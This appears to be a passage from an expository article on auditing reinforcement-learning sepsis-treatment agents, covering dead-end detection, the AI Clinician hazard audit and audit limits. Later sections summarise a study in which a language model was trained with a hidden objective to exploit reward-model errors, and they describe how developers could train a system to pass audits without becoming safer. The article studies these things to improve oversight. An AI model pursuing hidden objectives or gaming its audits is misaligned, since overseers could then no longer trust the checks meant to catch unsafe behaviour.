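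Another approach is to learn a policy that clinicians can read. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* divides patients into 19 decision regions and compares the usual treatment in each with the learned one. In 10 regions, doctors most often chose vasopressors, with or without fluids, while the learned policies recommended them in only 7 or 8. Policies trained with different reward functions were largely similar, which suggests that the exact reward mattered little. This is only partly reassuring, because all the reward functions may leave out the same thing.

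### Medical dead-ends

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) uses value functions to warn doctors rather than to choose treatments. It defines a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows.

One network learns from a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, and a second learns from a reward of +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Neither reward is discounted. Q_D denotes the death network's Q-values under the best later treatment, so −Q_D(s,a) is the lowest probability of death still achievable after treatment a in state s. A state is a dead-end exactly when Q_D is −1 for every treatment.

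Fatemi and colleagues also prove that a policy is safe, in a specific sense, if it chooses each treatment with probability at most 1 + Q_D(s,a). For instance, if a treatment leaves at least an 80% risk of death, the policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time.

This design avoids much of the ambiguity in ordinary value functions. Death is the only event with a reward, and that reward isn't discounted for delay, so a value of −0.5 can't reflect a small penalty or a distant one.

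The study used the records of 19,611 sepsis patients, of whom 1,881 died. To limit the effect of extreme extrapolations, Fatemi and colleagues took the median Q-value over the 25 treatments. They raised a red flag if this was below −0.25 in the death network and below 0.75 in the recovery network. A red flag therefore indicates a substantial risk, not certain death. These are the results for patients held out from training:

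| Result | Patients who died | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| In a flagged state 48 hours before the end of the record | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Given a flagged treatment 24 hours before the end | Over 12% | 0.6% |
| Under a red flag for more than 8 hours | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The held-out group had 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, so even these very low false-positive rates can make a large share of the flags wrong. If all of the patients had records going back 48 hours, the earliest flags would have covered about eight who died and five who survived, and the method would have missed 97% of the deaths at that point.

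The records can show only that a patient died under the treatment given, not whether a flagged death was unavoidable. They also count some patients as deaths at the point when doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. The networks may therefore have learned some signs that doctors were about to stop treatment, as well as signs that treatment could no longer work.

Fatemi and colleagues conclude that better treatments were often available when doctors chose a risky one. This conclusion depends on separating the effect of a treatment from the effect of the illness that prompted it. Other agents recommended no treatment for the sickest patients because they failed to separate the two. Fatemi and colleagues did not test their method on another hospital's records or ask clinicians to review the treatments it advised against.

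Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a revised method on 6,188 patients from a newer version of the database. The method estimates the full range of possible returns and judges a treatment by the average of its worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. It also lowers the values of treatments that the records don't cover. Its flags separated patients who died from those who survived with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the original method. The flags came about 10 hours earlier on average, but they came earlier for survivors too.

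More accurate estimates are a more likely explanation for the higher AUC than the focus on worst outcomes. Just adding the penalty for unfamiliar treatments to the original method raised its AUC to 0.77. The focus on worst outcomes probably doesn't explain the increase, because each return in the death network is either −1 or 0. A 5% risk of death therefore gives an average of −0.5 over the worst 10% of outcomes, and an 8% risk gives −0.8. With exact estimates, this average ranks patients in the same order as their risk of death until the risk reaches 10%, when the average reaches its minimum of −1. Killian and colleagues caution that nobody has validated the method thoroughly enough for immediate use.

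### An audit in five steps

An audit of a sepsis agent could combine these checks with the methods for inspecting critics and policies.

| Step | Example | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| List states that must have low values | Untreated shock, fluid overload | Disagreements about what counts as harm | Harms that nobody lists |
| Test the ordering | Lower the blood pressure in a record and compare the values | A critic that ignores a danger | A wrong reward, if the ordering comes from that reward |
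| Compare the critic with the policy | Count how often the policy picks the treatment with the highest Q-value | An actor that departs from its critic | Errors that both share |
| Repeat out of distribution | Use another hospital's records | Shortcuts that worked only in the first hospital | Conditions absent from both hospitals |
| Intervene | Change the suspected cause and see whether the recommendation changes | A false explanation | Other causes of the same behaviour |

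Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, carried out part of such an audit on the AI Clinician, testing its recommendations but not its values. The team, which included some of the system's original developers, used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazards, such as giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions, and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079.

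Even experts can't be certain that a list of unsafe scenarios is right. When average blood pressure was below 55, doctors chose the supposedly hazardous option 53.7% of the time. Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise relatively well. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) acknowledges that sepsis treatment has no ground truth. An independent panel of specialists validated that study's unsafe scenarios, which makes the list less arbitrary, but a panel might also reject a recommendation that is unusual but correct.

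An audit can miss a wrong reward if the auditors base their expected orderings of states on that reward. The AI Clinician's reward depends only on survival. Suppose two patients are equally likely to survive for 90 days, but one will have permanent kidney damage. An accurate critic gives them the same value and passes every test about survival. To find the omission, the auditors have to ask what doctors and patients want and include a comparison between these two patients. The critic then fails that comparison because it has correctly learned a reward that ignores kidney damage. The Crafter orderings of Naderi and colleagues had a similar gap, since none involved lava.

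The same limit applies to checks against real outcomes. *medDreamer* (2025) reports that its learned values for sepsis patients fell as mortality rose, and that this pattern was clearer than in a baseline derived from doctors' treatment. This is good evidence that the values reflect the risk of death, but this check would not reveal anything else the reward leaves out.

Comparing the critic with the policy would add little for the AI Clinician, because it chooses treatments by their Q-values. The comparison is more useful for actor-critic agents, whose actor and critic can learn different goals.

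The out-of-distribution step is hard to carry out cleanly. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) learned a reward from written clinical narratives in one database and tested its approach on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. The Dutch records lacked several variables, so the study had to train another reward model without them. It applied this model to the Dutch patients without adjusting it, but retrained the treatment policies on Dutch data. The test can therefore show whether that kind of reward works elsewhere, but not whether the original policy would be safe there.

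Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision in the training data and retrained the agent. The retrained agent recommended 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors made but only 6% fewer than the original agent recommended. The missing penalty therefore explains only a small part of the problem, unless the 30-point penalty was too weak. The state descriptions may also contribute, because an agent can't treat two patients differently if it assigns them to the same state.

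### Looking for an objective that someone has hidden

The people who examined the sepsis agents knew the reward and had some idea of where to look. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could succeed without this knowledge. The researchers taught a language model about supposed errors in the reward models that score chatbots' answers, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited other errors that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

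Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and they found the objective using methods that included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and failed to find it.

The result shows that a blind audit can work, but the conditions were favourable. Marks and colleagues had planted the objective, and the training data contained descriptions of the errors the model exploited. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, comparing them with the fourth team can't show how much the weights alone contributed. The exercise also didn't involve a critic, so it is better evidence for inspecting models in general than for reading value functions.

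### Cost, false reassurance and training to the test

Running a critic on edited states takes little compute, but writing the orderings takes expert time, and checking the critic's accuracy by repeated continuations can take a lot of time or compute. Such checks are impossible with patients, because an illness can't be restarted from an earlier state. Auditors can reduce the work by starting with the most serious harms, as Festor and colleagues did with their four hazards, but this leaves most decisions unchecked.

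An audit can also make people too confident. Festor and colleagues estimated the value of the original AI Clinician's policy at 99.5 and that of the doctors' decisions at 0. With a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death, and ignoring discounting, these values would correspond to almost no deaths under the agent and a 50% death rate under the doctors. In a similar group of patients studied by Gottesman and colleagues, 21% died. A hospital that trusted the estimates would greatly overrate the agent. One safeguard is to let a failed audit stop deployment without treating a passed audit as sufficient reason to go ahead.

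An audit stops being informative if developers train the system to pass it. Suppose a sepsis agent gives untreated shock a value of 50. Potential-based reward shaping, with a potential of 100 in that state, lowers the value to −50. The agent then looks much safer, but the best policy stays the same. Comparing the Q-values of two treatments in the same state avoids this problem because shaping subtracts the same potential from both. An actor-critic agent could still pass if training corrected its critic and left its actor unchanged, so auditors need to test the actor as well.

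Festor and colleagues' results have a related weakness, because the team measured improvement on the same four hazards it had penalised. The retrained agent recommended low doses of vasopressors more often, but none of the four hazards covers unnecessary low doses, so the count would have missed any harm from them. Auditors could keep some hazards secret from the developers and use them only for testing. If the penalised hazards became rarer while the secret ones did not, the agent would have learned to avoid those specific hazards without becoming safer in general.
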